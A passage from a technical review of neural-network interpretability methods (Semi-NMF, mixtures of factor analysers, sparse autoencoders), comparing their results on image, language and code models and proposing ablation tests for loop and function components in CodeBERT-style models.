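Results on images are more mixed. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) compared Semi-NMF with ten other methods on the image transformer DINOv2. From pairs of image grids, each showing the nine images that most activated one unit, three AI judges chose the grid with the clearer common theme. Semi-NMF won 78% of its comparisons, more than any other method. On a second image model, it won only 47% and came eighth of twelve entries, one of which was the model's own neurons.

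Other measures gave different results from the judges, even on DINOv2. One uses a separate image model to calculate how similar a unit's top images are. Semi-NMF scored 55.9 on this measure, below the 59.9 of DINOv2's original neurons. Moudgalya and colleagues judged components by whether their shaded programs looked coherent, and this kind of judgement can give a different answer from measuring coherence.

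Semi-NMF also lost a lot of information. Its reconstruction kept 57% of the variance in DINOv2's activations, and when Bağcı and colleagues replaced the activations with the reconstruction, image classification accuracy fell from 84.3% to 78.3%. An ablation that discarded the part of the activations missing from the reconstruction would include this drop in the component's measured effect.

Bağcı and colleagues also measured how stable the components were across runs with different seeds. Semi-NMF components had an average similarity of 77%, while the SAE designs ranged from 13% to 87%. These runs used 6,144 components and 400,000 pieces of images, so the 77% figure is a poor guide to the stability of ten components from one program.

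Their own method, DUNE, identifies which neurons in the previous layer cause a neuron to respond, groups these causes, and uses the groups to split the neuron into parts. The parts always add up to the neuron's original value, so there is no reconstruction error. In a steering test, the researchers tried to stop a captioning model from mentioning a chosen object. At one setting, DUNE removed the object from 54% of captions and kept 67% of the other objects. The best SAE setting removed it from 53% and kept 60%. Semi-NMF was not included in this test or in the study's tests on language models, so its high rank with the judges is not evidence that it steers well.

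### Regions instead of directions

All the methods so far describe a concept as a direction, or as a group of neurons with fixed weights. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, tried a different approach on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. A mixture of factor analysers divides the hidden states into regions and describes each state as

*x* = μₖ + *W*ₖ*z* + ε,

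where μₖ is the centre of region *k*, *W*ₖ contains the main directions in which states vary within that region, *z* gives the position along those directions, and ε is noise. The study used ten directions per region for its general analysis.

One region in Llama contained uses of the word "National", and the directions within it separated contexts such as sports leagues and government bodies. There could be a similar region for the word `for` in code, with a direction that separates its uses in loops from those in comments, but nobody appears to have looked for one.

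The study tested these regions on two benchmarks. The first uses facts about places and aims to change one attribute, such as the continent, by editing the hidden state. The second uses multiple-choice questions and aims to change which option the model selects by editing its representation of the answer's position. The table shows how often the edits had the intended effect. The supervised method learns from labelled examples where to make the edit.

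| Model and target | SAE features | Mixture of factor analysers | Best supervised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 71.7% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemma, language | 58.9% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma, country | 56.1% | 60.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma, answer position | 64.9% | 80.2% | 92.0% |
| Llama, continent | 70.6% | 81.6% | 81.1% |
| Llama, language | 56.8% | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Llama, country | 57.6% | 62.8% | 64.1% |
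| Llama, answer position | 65.6% | 70.5% | 91.7% |

The mixture did better than SAE features on every target. For the answer position in Gemma, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% when the researchers used only the centres of the regions, so much of the accuracy depended on the variation within regions. For facts about places, the centres alone were enough.

To steer the models, the researchers moved the hidden state part of the way towards a region's centre. In Gemma, this gave a median score roughly double that of SAE features, and in Llama the median was about a third higher, except in layer 8. Mentioning the concept in the prompt and using ReFT-r1, a supervised steering method, were both simpler and worked better still.

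*From Directions to Regions* did not include Semi-NMF in these comparisons. Its steering scores can't be compared with those of the earlier Semi-NMF study, because the two studies used different layers and set the steering strength differently. Both methods beat SAEs at steering, but there is no direct evidence on which is better.

### Interventions on code models

The best-documented interventions on code concern whether a program is correct. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) asked Gemma-2-2B to solve short Python problems and counted a solution as correct if it passed three tests. They searched public SAEs for features whose activity at the end of the prompt differed between problems the model went on to solve and those it got wrong.

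One feature predicted wrong solutions with an F1 score of 0.821, which they describe as reliable. But the model solved only 29.9% of the problems. Predicting "wrong" every time would have a precision of 0.701 and a recall of 1, and therefore an F1 of

2 × 0.701 × 1 / (0.701 + 1) = 0.824.

The feature therefore does no better on this measure than always giving the same answer. The area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on how common wrong solutions are, was about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

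Tahimic and Cheng steered the model with the feature that was active more often before correct solutions than before wrong ones by the largest margin, 22 percentage points. Adding its direction to the hidden state fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. On 1,000 problems at the original success rate, this would fix about 28 programs and break about 44, so the model would do slightly worse overall.

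Removing the direction had a much larger effect. Tahimic and Cheng changed every matrix that writes to the hidden state so that none could write in this direction. This broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% when they removed the direction of a control feature unrelated to correctness. The feature mainly promotes spaces, tabs and comments, and without it the model often wrote only comments or nothing at all. The model clearly needs the direction, but perhaps for writing code of any kind rather than for correctness.

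Another feature shows that a label based on activity can be misleading. It was active 20 percentage points more often before wrong solutions than before correct ones, which suggests that it represents errors. But when Tahimic and Cheng steered with it, the model repeated the digit 8, and the words the feature promoted most were mainly forms of "eight".

In 2024, Menon and colleagues trained SAEs on small transformers that had learned formal languages, which are artificial languages with exact grammatical rules, such as sequences of correctly nested brackets. These languages are simpler than programming languages but have the same kind of nesting. Many of the SAE features had clear interpretations, but features that tracked part of the input often had no causal effect on the model's predictions.

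No published study appears to have tested an NMF or Semi-NMF component for a loop, access modifier or function by intervening on it. The closest evidence for loops is Wilam's ablation, which did not use NMF and had a marginal effect. The only evidence for the three constructs that Moudgalya and colleagues named is where the components are active.

### A test for loop components

The models in *TASTY* would suit such a test because they predict running time. Some programs take quadratic time because they have one loop inside another. If the model uses the loop component to recognise this, removing the component from the tokens of the inner loop should make "quadratic" less likely and "linear" more likely. Single loops would be less suitable because the change would be from linear to constant time, and the GraphCodeBERT models rarely recognised constant-time programs.

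The analyst should compare the result with two controls. The first removes random groups of neurons, scaled to change the activations by the same amount, to show how much any disturbance of that size affects the prediction. The second removes the components for whitespace and brackets from the same tokens, to show whether the effect is specific to loops. If removing the whitespace components has as large an effect, the model may be relying on the indentation of the inner loop.

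The original CodeBERT does not predict running time, but it can fill in hidden words. Java allows `continue` only inside a loop, so the analyst can hide the word in the following line:

```java
if (x < 0) { continue; }
```

`continue` is a plausible completion inside a loop, while `return` is more likely outside one. If a component represents loops in general, removing it from the surrounding tokens should make `continue` less likely in both `for` and `while` loops. If the effect appears only in `for` loops, the component probably depends on the keyword. Adding the component to the tokens of a block outside any loop should make `continue` more likely there. The strength should match the component's usual coefficient in real loops, because a much larger value could change the output in ways that never occur when the model runs normally.

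Functions allow a similar test in Python, where `return` is valid only inside a function. Access modifiers are harder to test because they have little effect on the rest of the file. The analyst could hide `static` in "public static void main" and remove the modifier component from `public`, but a component that represents only the word `public` would pass this test too. Removing the component from `private` and `protected` as well would give better evidence, in declarations where the modifier affects which words are likely to follow.
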